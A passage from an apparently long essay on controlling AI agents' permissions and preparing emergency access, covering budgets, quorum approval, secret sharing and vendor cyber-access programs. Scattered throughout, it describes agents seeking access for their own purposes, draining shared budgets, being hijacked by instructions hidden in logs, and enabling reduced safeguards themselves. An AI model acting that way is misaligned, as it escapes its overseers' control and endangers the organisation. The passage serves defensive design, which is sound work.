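None of these tests involved a model seeking access for its own purposes. Such a model would save its budget only to spend it on something worse, and the prices would help it, because a high price can reveal that a resource is sensitive. It could also use up the budget on purpose. Sub-agents share their parent's budget, so a hijacked sub-agent could leave the others without access during an attack.

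An agent that has its own reasons to seek access therefore can't be trusted to weigh the price of that access. Parkinson and colleagues don't rely on it to, since their ceiling, leases and budget apply whether or not the model uses the prices. Visible prices help the company by reducing waste by agents that are working properly. A single price can mislead even those agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a task that an agent could complete either by reading sensitive local data or by sending data to an outside service, and the better plan depends on the company's policy.

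### The Singapore Consensus

The companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus gives similar but more general advice. It recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task instead of a lasting agent identity, and check access before each tool runs. Companies that deploy agents should decide which actions need fresh authorization and avoid giving agents wide access to the machines they run on. Cloud providers should supply isolated environments that restrict both file and network access, because an agent can use either one to escape if only the other is restricted.

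The companion also cites OpenAI's position that agents should be unable to take some actions and should need a human to authorize others again. The table divides work the same way, into tasks for humans only and tasks that need emergency access. China's industry ministry, which the companion also cites, goes further and recommends that companies not let agents use administrator privileges at all. A company that followed this recommendation would have to build its emergency access from narrower rights, which is safer but takes more preparation.

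Elastic least privilege also changes access with the task, but it grants anything inside the envelope that fits within the budget, whereas the companion calls for explicit authorization for more access. The owner arguably gave that authorization in advance by drawing the envelope. This seems a reasonable justification for letting the agent read another folder of code, but a weak one for letting it revoke credentials, because an owner who drew the envelope months ago didn't know that an intruder would be writing some of the text the agent reads.

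### Signs that permissions are too tight or too loose

The most direct sign of tight permissions is a false denial, the refusal of something the task needed. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured false denials in IsolateGPT, a system that isolates an agent's tools from one another. On tasks that needed several tools, IsolateGPT wrongly blocked up to 20% of harmless actions, and the success rate dropped by up to 34%. Their own system, SEAgent, completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent and stopped every attack in their tests.

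Those tests are based on the assumption that agents overreach only when an attacker prompts them to, which Yang and colleagues' results contradict. But the method still works well for measuring false denials. A company could replay the log searches from its last incident against its current permissions and count the refusals.

Approval requests are a second sign, but they are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Parkinson and colleagues. Either nearly all the requests were proper, in which case the permissions were too tight, or people had stopped reading the prompts. A company can find out which by occasionally inserting an improper request and checking whether anyone refuses it. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who face too many prompts start to grant lasting approvals, which loosens permissions that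 were meant to be tight.

The third sign is workarounds, such as hospital staff opening records through the emergency route for routine care, or an agent turning to a more powerful tool when the narrow one fails. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes stopping an agent after repeated refusals or failed repairs and handing the problem to a human. Each stop means that either the rules or the agent is wrong, so somebody has to look at the task before widening any permissions.

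Unused rights are a sign that permissions are too loose. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which identities across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions. They suggest that owners regularly review each agent's permissions. The owner considers adding a permission to the baseline if the agent has borrowed it in most of its recent tasks, and removing a baseline permission if the agent hasn't used it for a set period. Frequent use shows that an agent needs a permission, but not that it is safe for the agent to hold it permanently.

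This review would work poorly for defensive permissions, because permission to isolate a machine looks useless in any month without an attack. A strict reviewer would delete it, and a nervous one would keep it as standing access. It is better to move it from everyday permissions to prepared emergency access.

Counting rights one at a time also misses what agents can do together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, describes an agent that can't open sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. He proposes a map of influence, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided their combined permissions reach far enough across the company to pass a threshold. The map shows what could happen, so it will flag many harmless pairs. It is most useful for finding agents whose permissions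 look small until somebody checks who acts on their output.

### The coding agent's permissions

The coding agent in the opening example can read and write one repository. Its owner can also let it read the product's alerts and logs, with secrets and customer data masked, because it needs these to fix ordinary faults. The agent can still propose patches, but a human should merge them, because the build system builds whatever is in the repository into the product. On Parisel's map, the agent's influence therefore extends to every server that runs the product. Humans keep the permissions to rebuild and delete.

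The responders wanted the agent to search every server's logs, but that task fits neither everyday permissions nor an elastic budget. Logs contain both untrusted text and sensitive data, so the multiplier is 3. If each server's logs count as one read permission and the settings are those of the paper's example, an agent that asks for one server a minute gets eight and doesn't have enough budget left for the ninth. Nothing the budget measures distinguishes a responder's urgent search from the hijacked agent's collection of private code. The owner can tell them apart by knowing which task the agent is supposed to be doing, so someone who knows that an attack is under way has to approve the wider search.

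The agent that finds the credentials should not also revoke them. Once it has read the logs, its session contains the intruder's text and the company's secrets, so the ceiling forbids adding the power to change anything. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent reads the same logs again. Parkinson and colleagues would allow either a single-use exception or a trusted step that cleans the data before another session receives it. In this case, the coding agent could list the credential identifiers, a human could check the list against the sign-in records, and a second agent that has never seen the logs could suspend the credentials on the list.

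The coding agent would also have to search in a fresh session without write access to the repository, because anything it wrote there could leak secrets from the logs or carry the intruder's instructions into the product. The company therefore prepares emergency access that lets the agent read every server's logs and write its findings in one place, but not write to any other system.

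## Preparing emergency access before an attack

During an attack, the coding agent needs wider access than its everyday permissions give it. The company can grant that access now and leave it on, keep access narrow and improvise an extension once an attack begins, or set up emergency access in advance that stays off until somebody activates it.

A company that never chooses how to handle emergency access will probably end up improvising. During the attack, somebody has to work out what the agent needs, create a role for it, find a person authorized to approve the role and, if the model refuses the work, find another model. Tired people doing this at night are likely to grant too much, because an administrator role will certainly be enough and nobody has time to test a narrower one. Standing broad access avoids the delay, but the agent then also has that access when there is no attack.

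### The case against standing emergency accounts

*The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper from a company that sells a product in this field, claims that standing emergency accounts often contribute to the incidents they are meant to solve. It attributes the breach that Microsoft detected in January 2024 to such an account.

Microsoft reports that a Russian state group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second sign-in step. The group then found an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to give its own new applications permission to read staff mailboxes. Microsoft describes both the account and the application as leftovers from testing, and doesn't suggest that either was for emergencies. The breach is therefore good evidence against forgotten standing access, but weak evidence against emergency accounts that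 people monitor and test.

The attack is still relevant to emergency accounts. The attackers took their most damaging step with an application's permissions, and AI agents often sign in with the same kind of identity. Microsoft also advises customers to make sure that emergency credentials never expire and that the automatic cleanup of unused accounts skips them. An account that has to work after a year without use needs this, but the exemption also removes a check that might catch a forgotten account. Only upkeep then distinguishes an emergency account from a forgotten one, and an intruder could discover a lapse before the organization does. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends new credentials every 90 days, and warns that an organization that neglects its accounts may learn during a crisis that the credentials have expired or the alerts don't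 work.

The argument for permanently active emergency accounts is the risk of a lockout when nobody is left to approve an activation. A company can accept both this argument and the one against such accounts, because they apply to different holders. A human administrator needs a way in when the approval system fails, and a permanently active account gives her one. An AI agent doesn't need its own, because the administrator can sign in with hers and switch on the agent's access. The company can therefore keep two permanently active emergency accounts for people and none for agents.

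### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation can show what the choice of design depends on. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are in millions of dollars a year.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an agent becomes compromised. The company then loses 100 if the agent has broad access and 5 if it has narrow access. There is also a 5% chance of an attack in which the agents could help, and the company loses 0.5 for each hour they wait for access. They wait 0 hours with standing access, 24 with improvised access and 1 with prepared access. Prepared access also costs 0.1 a year in upkeep, and a compromised agent opens it with probability c = 0.1.

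| Design | Compromised agent | Delay during an attack | Upkeep | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing broad access | 0.01 × 100 = 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Narrow access, improvised extension | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 24 = 0.60 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Prepared emergency access | 0.01 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) = 0.145 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.27 |

Prepared access has the lowest expected loss, and this would hold even if compromised agents opened it considerably more often. Its expected loss would match that of improvised access only at c = 0.5, when half of compromised agents open it.

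The result is more sensitive to how long improvising takes. If it takes t hours, the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.025t. Below about 9 hours, this is less than the 0.27 for preparing, so a company that can improvise that quickly loses money by preparing. Above 38 hours, it is more than the 1.00 for standing broad access. This may explain why companies where approvals take days keep standing access. Their managers are right that waiting costs too much, but they overlook the cheaper option of getting the approvals beforehand.

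Treating every hour of delay as equally harmful is crude. If an intruder copies the customer database in the first twenty minutes, the rest of the day's delay adds little damage, but when an intruder spreads from server to server, each hour does more damage than the one before.

### When the attack reaches the defenders

So far, the calculation treats an attack and a compromised agent as separate events. Let r be the chance that the defending agents are compromised, given that an attack is under way. If they are compromised, activating the emergency access gives them broad access, and the company loses 100 instead of 5. This adds 0.05 × 95 × r = 4.75r to the expected loss. At r = 0.08, the total for prepared access reaches 0.65, so above 8% it is worse than narrow access with an improvised extension.

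That threshold favors improvised access because it assumes that responders notice every compromised agent during the 24 hours before they grant the extension. If they notice only half, improvised access incurs half of the extra loss and the threshold rises to 16%. If they notice none, prepared access is better at any r. Standing broad access incurs all of the extra loss, so it still has the highest total loss of the three designs.

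If the defenders share nothing with the attacker, r may be close to the ordinary 1%, which adds only about 0.05. If both run on the same model, r could be many times higher. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training produced, so whatever in the weights led one copy to attack is also in the others. Text that hijacks one copy will probably hijack another too. Sharing other things, such as a credential store or a build system, also raises r. A company can separate those in advance, but it can't give two copies of a model different training.

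Responders may not know which model is behind an attack. Hugging Face did not know when it published its disclosure, five days before OpenAI confirmed that the models were its own. A company that had prepared only those same models for defense could have used them throughout the response without realizing they were also behind the attack. Preparing models from two developers is therefore worthwhile, because responders can at least compare the models' findings.

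A company can't estimate r from its own records because it would need data from many attacks. But it can reduce the amount that r multiplies, which is the extra loss a compromised agent causes when it has emergency access. Suppose emergency access only lets agents read logs, so that a compromised agent causes a loss of 30 instead of 100. The expected loss for prepared access falls to 0.20, the extra term falls to 0.05 × 25 × r = 1.25r, and the threshold rises from 8% to 36%. This assumes that humans can act on the agents' findings about as quickly as the agents could. If they can, strict limits on emergency access protect the company even when it has badly underestimated r.

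### Dormant roles and sealed credentials

The prepared access must include both technical access to the logs and a model that will do the work. Organizations usually prepare technical access as a dormant role, a set of permissions that exists in the access system but that nobody currently holds. For the coding agent, the role would permit reading the log store and writing to one folder, and it would expire a few hours after activation. Somebody can work out the role's scope and test it on last month's logs when no attack is under way.

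*The Data Enclave Advantage* proposes request-only accounts. If the company uses them, someone who steals one can only request the role, and each request immediately alerts the security team. However, a dormant role can be activated only while the access system works, so an intruder who wants to slow the response has good reason to damage that system.

Sealed credentials are for that case. Microsoft advises customers to store emergency sign-in keys in fireproof safes in separate places, and to change the combinations when somebody who knows them leaves. The emergency account should use a different sign-in method from the administrators' normal accounts, and emergency access to cloud services shouldn't depend on the company's own servers. If sign-in needs a device, the device should have two network connections that can't fail for the same reason. These rules are meant to prevent a single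 fault from blocking both normal and emergency access.

*Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* (2025) adapts the emergency access rules for people's accounts to a service principal, the identity under which a program signs in to Microsoft's Entra. The administrator creates the private key on a small hardware device, and the key never leaves it. Every sign-in raises an urgent alert, and a separate system regularly checks that the alerts still work. This arrangement suits systems where AI agents run, because an agent can't copy a key from a device in a locked drawer the way it could copy a password left in a file.

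The same design gives the service principal the highest administrator role, on the grounds that nobody can predict what will go wrong. That may be right for recovering from a lockout, where a human holds the device, but giving an AI agent that role would bring back most of the risk that the low limit on its permissions removed. Administrators disagree about the idea even when no AI agent is involved. A poll in *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* drew 817 votes, with no clear consensus. The company can use the hardware key and the alerts but attach them to the narrow role for reading logs.

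### A model on the company's own machines

A role and a key are no use if the model refuses the work, as hosted models did at Hugging Face. Hugging Face advises having an open-weight model ready. Besides downloading the model, a company needs machines with enough memory to run it, tools that connect it to the log store, and somebody who has already used it on an old incident.

Not every victim can afford a server full of expensive processors. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for organizations without one. Another replied that four small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, well enough for this kind of analysis. Neither said they had tried this on an attack, so a small organization should test its setup before relying on it.

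Flynn (2026), Google's head of security and privacy, argues in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that smaller open-weight models may struggle with complex repairs and leave teams to build their own tools. He was launching a competing Google service when he wrote this. His argument concerns repairing software flaws, which is harder than putting a log in order, so it is a weaker reason to avoid these models for tracing an intruder than for patching.

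If the company runs the model in-house, there is also no outside provider watching for misuse. A model with few refusals will work for whoever controls its machine, including an intruder. The company should therefore keep the model on machines that its ordinary administrator accounts can't reach, and send a copy of the logs to those machines. It should also keep the model turned off except during drills and emergencies.

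### Approval in advance and OpenAI's Daybreak

A company that prefers hosted models can ask the developer in advance for fewer refusals. OpenAI began offering this in February 2026. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk of a request depends on who makes it and how they use the answer, as well as on the model, so more thoroughly verified users should get more access. The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. About 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

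Customers without approval get the standard safeguards, which allow code review, patching and general defensive work. The Daybreak Blue tier reduces refusals for malware analysis, incident response and similar tasks. Daybreak Red covers authorized attacks on a customer's own systems and gives access to specialized cyber models. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is for organizations. OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval, even to customers with a commercial contract.

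Approval takes effect only after an owner of the customer's account enables Daybreak for particular users or projects and somebody turns it on for each request. It is off by default in the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't extend the access to customers or outside users. They can still get refusals.

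Daybreak is close to prepared emergency access, because the customer gets approval in advance and the safeguards aren't reduced until somebody turns it on. But nothing restricts its use to emergencies. Programs that call the models directly turn Daybreak on with a setting in the request, so an agent that writes its own requests in an enabled project could presumably turn it on by itself. A company that wants an emergency switch should therefore use the account owner's setting to keep Daybreak disabled for the project between emergencies. According to OpenAI, someone who owns only the project can't change that setting, so the company needs an account owner on call at weekends.

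Two of OpenAI's access rules could surprise responders. Incident response falls under Blue, but for the newest general models in OpenAI's list, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place and only Red reduces refusals. A company with Blue approval might therefore find during an attack that it has to use an older model. OpenAI also accepts direct calls to its most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, only from internet addresses the customer has registered, unless this default is changed. A company rebuilding its network may be calling from an unregistered address.

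### Anthropic's and Google's programs

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is a similar scheme with three tiers. Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, and is open to individuals and organizations. Red Team Access covers authorized attacks, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Large customers assign the access to a role or a workspace, and Anthropic advises anyone with several tiers to "treat each grant like any other privileged access." On its Team plan, the access turns on automatically for every user, so a company on that plan has standing access even if it doesn't want it.

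Some of the rules conflict with common ways of preparing for an emergency. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access requires customers to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. After that date, it doesn't allow long-lived keys. A company therefore can't keep a spare key in a safe for months and has to prepare a way to obtain a new credential instead. Red Team Access allows at most 75 users and Specialized Access 25, and every administrator counts toward the limit. If a customer using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose that access until the number comes down. A manager who adds ten helpers during an attack could therefore cut off the people already working.

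Anthropic also publishes review targets of two days for Defense Access applications and two weeks for Red Team Access applications, although high demand is currently slowing Red Team reviews. Customers who use its Mythos models through a cloud provider wait about five business days more. But AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic approved three hours after its safeguards blocked them. It suggests that applicants get approved because they have published work tied to a specific organization.

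If refusals are the cause of the defenders' delay, these times can be used in the earlier calculation. With a delay of three hours, improvising has an expected loss of 0.125, less than the 0.27 for prepared access. With a delay of two days, the expected loss rises to 1.25, more than that of standing broad access. An unknown company can't count on a delay of only three hours, and applying in advance requires little beyond the paperwork.

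Google launched its equivalent on September 2, 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants. Customers may give access only to their internal security, incident response or testing teams, must track which employees use it, and may not pass it on. Flynn counted more than 650 partners at the launch, with priority going to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Google promises to answer eligible applicants as soon as it can but sets no target time. The program permits malware analysis but focuses on finding and patching flaws, so it seems more useful for fixing the flaw an intruder exploited than for tracing what the intruder did.

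All these schemes give access to teams, projects or workspaces, so the coding agent can't carry over approval from its normal project when it is repurposed. A customer service agent is even harder to repurpose, because OpenAI forbids enabling Daybreak for projects that serve customers. The company would have to run a separate copy of the agent in an approved project, with the credentials for its emergency role.

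### Depending on the provider

An approved company still depends on somebody else's decision, because AI companies now choose which defenders get the strongest tools (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). OpenAI says it uses identity checks and objective criteria to avoid deciding arbitrarily. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that it could be forced to share its access, and is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or police. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they leave some legitimate defenders with a weaker model or none.

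Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules. An intruder who misuses a company's stolen account could therefore cause the company to lose some or all access during the attack. Governments can intervene too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, reports that the US government issued its directive about Fable 5 three days after Anthropic launched the model. A plan that relies on one hosted model therefore needs a second model that the same decision wouldn't affect.

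The provider will usually keep a copy of what the responders send to watch for misuse. Anthropic requires this by default but exempts some organizations, and Daybreak approval doesn't include OpenAI's option to keep no data. The copy would include any working credentials the responders failed to mask in the logs, which is a reason to prepare a self-hosted model even after a provider has granted approval.

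Organizations that can manage neither option can arrange for a security firm to help. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes approved partners that use its cyber models on behalf of customers, including for incident response. The partner keeps the access to the model and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. Anthropic allows a similar arrangement, in which the customer receives only finished work and never gives the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes putting the model into security products that companies already use.

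For a hospital, this may be the most realistic preparation. The hospital still has to create a dormant role for the firm's staff or agents, because OpenAI's approval of the firm doesn't give the firm access to the hospital's servers. The hospital should also ask how many other customers the firm has promised to help, since one flaw in widely used software could make them all need help at the same time.

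### Which defenders should receive the access

The company still has to decide who or what will use the emergency access. It could repurpose general agents, keep agents used only for defense, write automation that carries out the same steps every time, or rely on human responders.

The main argument for dedicated agents seems to be that they know more about security, but the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI says in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it trained the specialized model mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to beat the general one on every security test. In an example involving a published software flaw, the general model refused by default to write code demonstrating the flaw, but wrote it when given trusted access. Only the specialized model would run the code against a live system. OpenAI recommends the general model with trusted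 access for most defensive work.

Google DeepMind (2026) reported a larger benefit from specializing, saying that 3.5 Flash Cyber finds and patches flaws more effectively than its general Flash models. Both companies are describing their own products. Their claims are compatible because the Flash models are Google's fast, inexpensive line, and a specialist could beat them without beating the best general model. For reading logs, a strong general model is probably good enough, as it was at Hugging Face.

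Separation from everyday work is a better reason to have dedicated agents. The coding agent reads public issues and other people's code all year, so a hidden instruction may already be in its memory when the emergency begins. A dedicated agent can have its own credentials, a clean memory and a model from another developer, all of which should reduce r. But there will be fewer dedicated agents than general ones, and they cost money while idle. If the company has them triage alerts in the meantime, they will read intruders' text every day and lose part of the benefit.

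The company can get much of this separation without dedicated agents. The coding agent is risky to repurpose because of its memory, its credentials and the project it runs in, and a new session can leave all three behind. The company would then reuse only the model and the computing capacity, and start as many new sessions as it needs to review the logs. These sessions would still share the model's faults, so the company would want to run at least some of them on a second model.

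Fixed automation removes a different risk, that text in a log will manipulate the tool responding to an attack. Reclaim Security, a company that repairs customers' security settings, uses Anthropic's models for research but says that the model "never runs the fix." Fixed, reversible steps do that. A script that suspends the credentials on a list, for example, doesn't read logs. But it also can't detect errors in the list, so it would lock out the entire staff if their credentials were on it. Such a script can handle only situations that somebody foresaw, so responders need another way to investigate an unfamiliar attack.

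Humans are much slower than agents, and a misleading report can deceive them too. But they don't have a model's training faults, and they can call a colleague to ask whether a strange sign-in was theirs. They are most valuable when an action is hard to undo or a defender has to judge whether the agents can be trusted.

For the six defensive tasks, this suggests using a dedicated agent to triage alerts and fresh copies of a general model to read logs. Fixed scripts would isolate machines and suspend credentials, and a human would check each list of targets before starting the script. The everyday rules for patching, rebuilding and deleting would still apply. The AI agents would then have emergency access only to read logs and write up findings. In the calculation, prepared access of this kind stays worthwhile up to r = 36%.

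The drawback is that somebody has to be awake to start the scripts. If the intruder does its damage in minutes, a check that takes a quarter of an hour may come too late. A company that faces this risk could let the dedicated agent start the isolation script on one machine at a time, chosen from a list that excludes the servers everything else depends on. A compromised agent could then disconnect a few machines before somebody noticed, but a human could reconnect them.

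## Deciding who can activate emergency access

Prepared emergency access stays off until it is activated, and the company has to decide beforehand who or what may activate it. The company could let one responder activate the access alone and have someone review the decision later, or it could require several named people to agree. It could also let a detection system activate the access automatically, or let the agent that would use the access activate it.

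Any of these rules can fail in two ways. Emergency access may stay off during a real attack because nobody answers the telephone or the detector misses the intruder. There may also be a false trigger, where access turns on without an emergency, either by mistake or because somebody staged one.

### One person, with review afterwards

The argument for letting one person decide is that refusing access can also do harm. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, complained that security systems rarely consider the risk of not granting access. In his example, an employee comes in early on the day of a deadline and finds that somebody has changed the printer's settings. Only an administrator may correct them, and the administrator cannot be found. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compare too little access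 to a denial of service, an attack that stops people from using a system.

Povey's remedy is optimistic access control. He sorts actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow, dangerous ones, which the rules forbid outright, and questionable ones, which may be proper but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. Correcting the printer settings falls into the questionable category. An ordinary system refuses questionable actions, but an optimistic system allows them immediately and records them. An administrator later reverses any that were improper.

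That only works if the administrator can reverse them, so Povey requires every operation to have a compensating operation that returns the data to a valid state. Each operation must also write an entry to a log that users can add to but not change, with everything needed to reconstruct the operation and the step that reverses it. Povey built a prototype for Unix computers that copies a file before the user alters it and can restore everything changed in a session. If log space runs short, the prototype stops the session and undoes it, so users can't avoid logging by filling the disk.

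Povey admits that restoring a file doesn't always undo the damage. If a user loosens the permissions on the password file for ten minutes, an administrator can tighten them again but can't be sure what the user did in between. Povey also left reversing network actions to future work. Responders can reconnect an isolated machine and reinstate a suspended credential, but they can't recall a message that has left the company.

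Reading logs doesn't meet Povey's conditions, because he wanted to protect data from improper changes, not from disclosure. The company can partly compensate for a leak by replacing every password the agent read, but it can't replace customers' names.

*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) describes a more restrictive model than pure optimistic access control, which grants anything that nobody has classed as dangerous. The company writes a regular policy and one or more emergency levels, each of which allows everything the regular policy allows and more. A level has no effect until somebody activates it, and a separate policy lists who may do so. When a user asks for something the regular policy forbids, the system checks the active levels, starting with those closest to the regular policy, and applies the first that allows the request. If none does,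 the system refuses, so emergency access is limited to what somebody wrote into a level beforehand.

Each level can carry obligations, such as detailed logging or a confirmation screen that explains what the rules normally forbid, why, and what could go wrong. By confirming, the user accepts responsibility for any misuse. If the system can't fulfill an obligation, it must refuse access. This guarantees a record of every emergency action, but it also means that an intruder can block emergency access by disabling the log. A company that adopts this rule needs a second place to write the log.

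Brucker and Petritsch allow emergency actions that can't be undone. In their example, an emergency level lets every user read any medical record, which can't be reversed once the user has read it. The safeguard is that the user is accountable for the access. An AI agent can't be accountable in that sense, so a responder has to confirm the emergency access on its behalf, and the log has to link each of the agent's actions to that responder. However, the responder confirms only once, before seeing most of what the agent does.

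Their main model also guarantees that nobody loses a right when a level becomes active. That suits a hospital, but the coding agent has to give up write access to its repository while it searches the logs. For such cases, Brucker and Petritsch describe an extension in which emergency levels take rights away. An action is then allowed only if the regular policy permits it and no active level prohibits it. A company defending itself against a rogue AI would want both kinds of level and might well activate the restrictive one first.

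### Requiring several approvers

A quorum rule requires k of n named approvers to agree before anyone can activate emergency access. Povey suggested studying such rules as a way to reduce misuse of his system.

Suppose a company names five approvers. During an attack, each is reachable in time with probability 0.8. If the request is deceptive, each approves it wrongly with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, and for now the approvers' availability and mistakes are independent. The chance of reaching at least three of the five is

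10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

and the chance that at least three approve a deceptive request comes from the same formula with 0.05 in place of 0.8 and 0.95 in place of 0.2. This assumes that all five consider the request, which is the worst case.

| Approvals needed | Enough approvers reachable | False approval, independent mistakes | False approval, with a 2% chance of shared forged evidence |
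|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% | 2.0% |

Letting any one of five people approve emergency access is a poor rule because someone who sends a deceptive request can try all five and needs to fool only one. The request would succeed 22.6% of the time, compared with 5% if it went to a single named person on duty. A company that wants one person to decide should therefore send each request only to whoever is on duty.

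Requiring three approvals instead of two makes false approval about twenty times rarer, but in about one attack in seventeen the company can't find three people in time. Naming more approvers recovers most of the lost availability. With three approvals required from a list of seven people, availability rises to 99.5% and the false approval rate rises to only 0.38%.

The last column of the table assumes a 2% chance that all five approvers see the same forged evidence and believe it. False approval at three of five then rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. Requiring a fourth approval makes almost no difference, and even requiring all five would leave the rate at 2%, because everyone is relying on the same false report. Giving the approvers different evidence would help more. One could telephone the engineer who runs the affected server while another checks sign-in records on a system that no agent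 can write to. If such checks cut the chance of a shared mistake from 2% to 0.5%, false approval at three of five falls to about 0.6%.

Approvers can also become unreachable at the same time. If an outage cuts off all five in one of every twenty attacks, the chance of reaching at least three falls to about 89%. The list should therefore include people in different places who use different telephone networks.

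The quorum may not be able to grant some of the access. If the coding agent needs a hosted model with reduced refusals, the owner of the company's account with the model's provider may have to enable it. If there is only one such owner, who is also reachable 80% of the time, the chance of reaching both a quorum and an owner is about 75%. Adding a second owner raises it to about 90%.

### Enforcing a quorum with secret sharing

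A written quorum rule doesn't stop an administrator who holds the credential alone. Software can count the approvals, but an intruder who controls the access system can change the count. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a method that can make the credential unusable until enough people cooperate. The method divides a secret, such as the key to an emergency account, into n pieces. Any k pieces are enough to rebuild the secret, and k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

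The method works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. For a quorum of three out of five, a program picks a random parabola whose height at zero is the secret. It gives each of the five approvers one height, at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Any three of them can work out the parabola and use it to find the secret.

Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with too few pieces. Take the prime 11, the secret 7 and the parabola 7 + 3x + 2x². The heights are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72, so the pieces are the remainders 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6. The holders of the first three pieces can recover the secret by computing

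3 × (first piece) − 3 × (second piece) + (third piece) = 3 − 30 + 1 = −26

which leaves a remainder of 7. If only the first two holders meet, they know that the secret is −27 plus the third piece. That piece could be anything from 0 to 10, and each value gives a different secret, so they have learned nothing. Real keys need a far larger prime, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

If any three of five pieces can rebuild the key, a company that loses two pieces can still rebuild it, while an intruder who copies two of the remaining three can't. Ordinary padlocks could enforce the same rule, but the company would need ten locks and each approver would carry six keys. Shamir cites a puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet. The solution takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

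The company can also issue new pieces of the same key by choosing a new parabola with the same height at zero. An intruder who copied two pieces last year then can't combine them with one stolen this year. Shamir suggests giving senior people more pieces, so that a company's president could sign a check alone while ordinary executives need two colleagues. This seems unwise for emergency access, because an attacker would need to fool only the president.

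The key is most at risk when the approvers combine their pieces. In Shamir's check-signing example, a device rebuilds a temporary copy of the whole key and later destroys it. Whoever controls the device while that copy exists can take the key, so no agent should be able to access the device. The company should also replace the key after every use.

The pieces of a split key don't record what their holders agreed to. If three people combine their pieces to open the logs for two hours, the key they rebuild still opens everything the account can open. When the access system is working, the company can instead have each approver sign the exact request and let the system count the signatures. Secret sharing is better suited to the sealed credentials the company keeps for when that system has failed or an intruder controls it.

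### Letting a detector decide

An automatic trigger activates emergency access as soon as a detector reports an attack. It works at night and at weekends, when approvers may be hard to reach. But attacks are rare, so most alerts from even a good detector will be false alarms.

Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a serious attack each year. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days. In an average year it produces 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 true activations and 365 × 0.001 = 0.365 false ones. The false share is

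0.365 / (0.365 + 0.0495) = 88%

or about seven in eight. The company gets a false activation roughly every three years and a true one every twenty. A detector that caught every attack would leave the false share at 88%, because nearly all the activations come from the days without an attack. For half of the activations to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about twenty years. These figures are also invented, and a company would have to measure its own false-alarm rate before relying on a trigger.

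Requiring two detectors to agree greatly reduces false activations if their errors are independent. If each has the rates above, both raise a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days, and less than 1% of activations are false. Two detectors that read the same logs won't be independent, since one strange batch of entries can set off both. A decoy account and a network monitor would be a better pair. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) recommended detection that correlates activity across agents, identities and systems instead of handling alerts one by one. Such detection could supply the second signal if the company can correlate activity better than Hugging Face did.

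Whether it is tolerable for 88% of activations to be false depends on what each activation does. At the earlier figure of $500,000 per hour of delay, a trigger that saves one hour per detected attack would save about $25,000 in an average year, so it is worthwhile only if each false activation costs less than about $68,000. Disconnecting one server for an hour may well cost less, but giving a compromised agent access to every server's logs probably costs more.

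A trigger can open only part of the data at first. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes emergency access to health records when the patient can't consent. The system checks a request against verified evidence of the emergency and releases only the smallest set of relevant records. A company could do something similar with logs. Evidence of a stolen token on the payment server would open that server's logs, and the rest would stay closed until evidence showed they were relevant or a person intervened.

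### Letting the agent activate its own access

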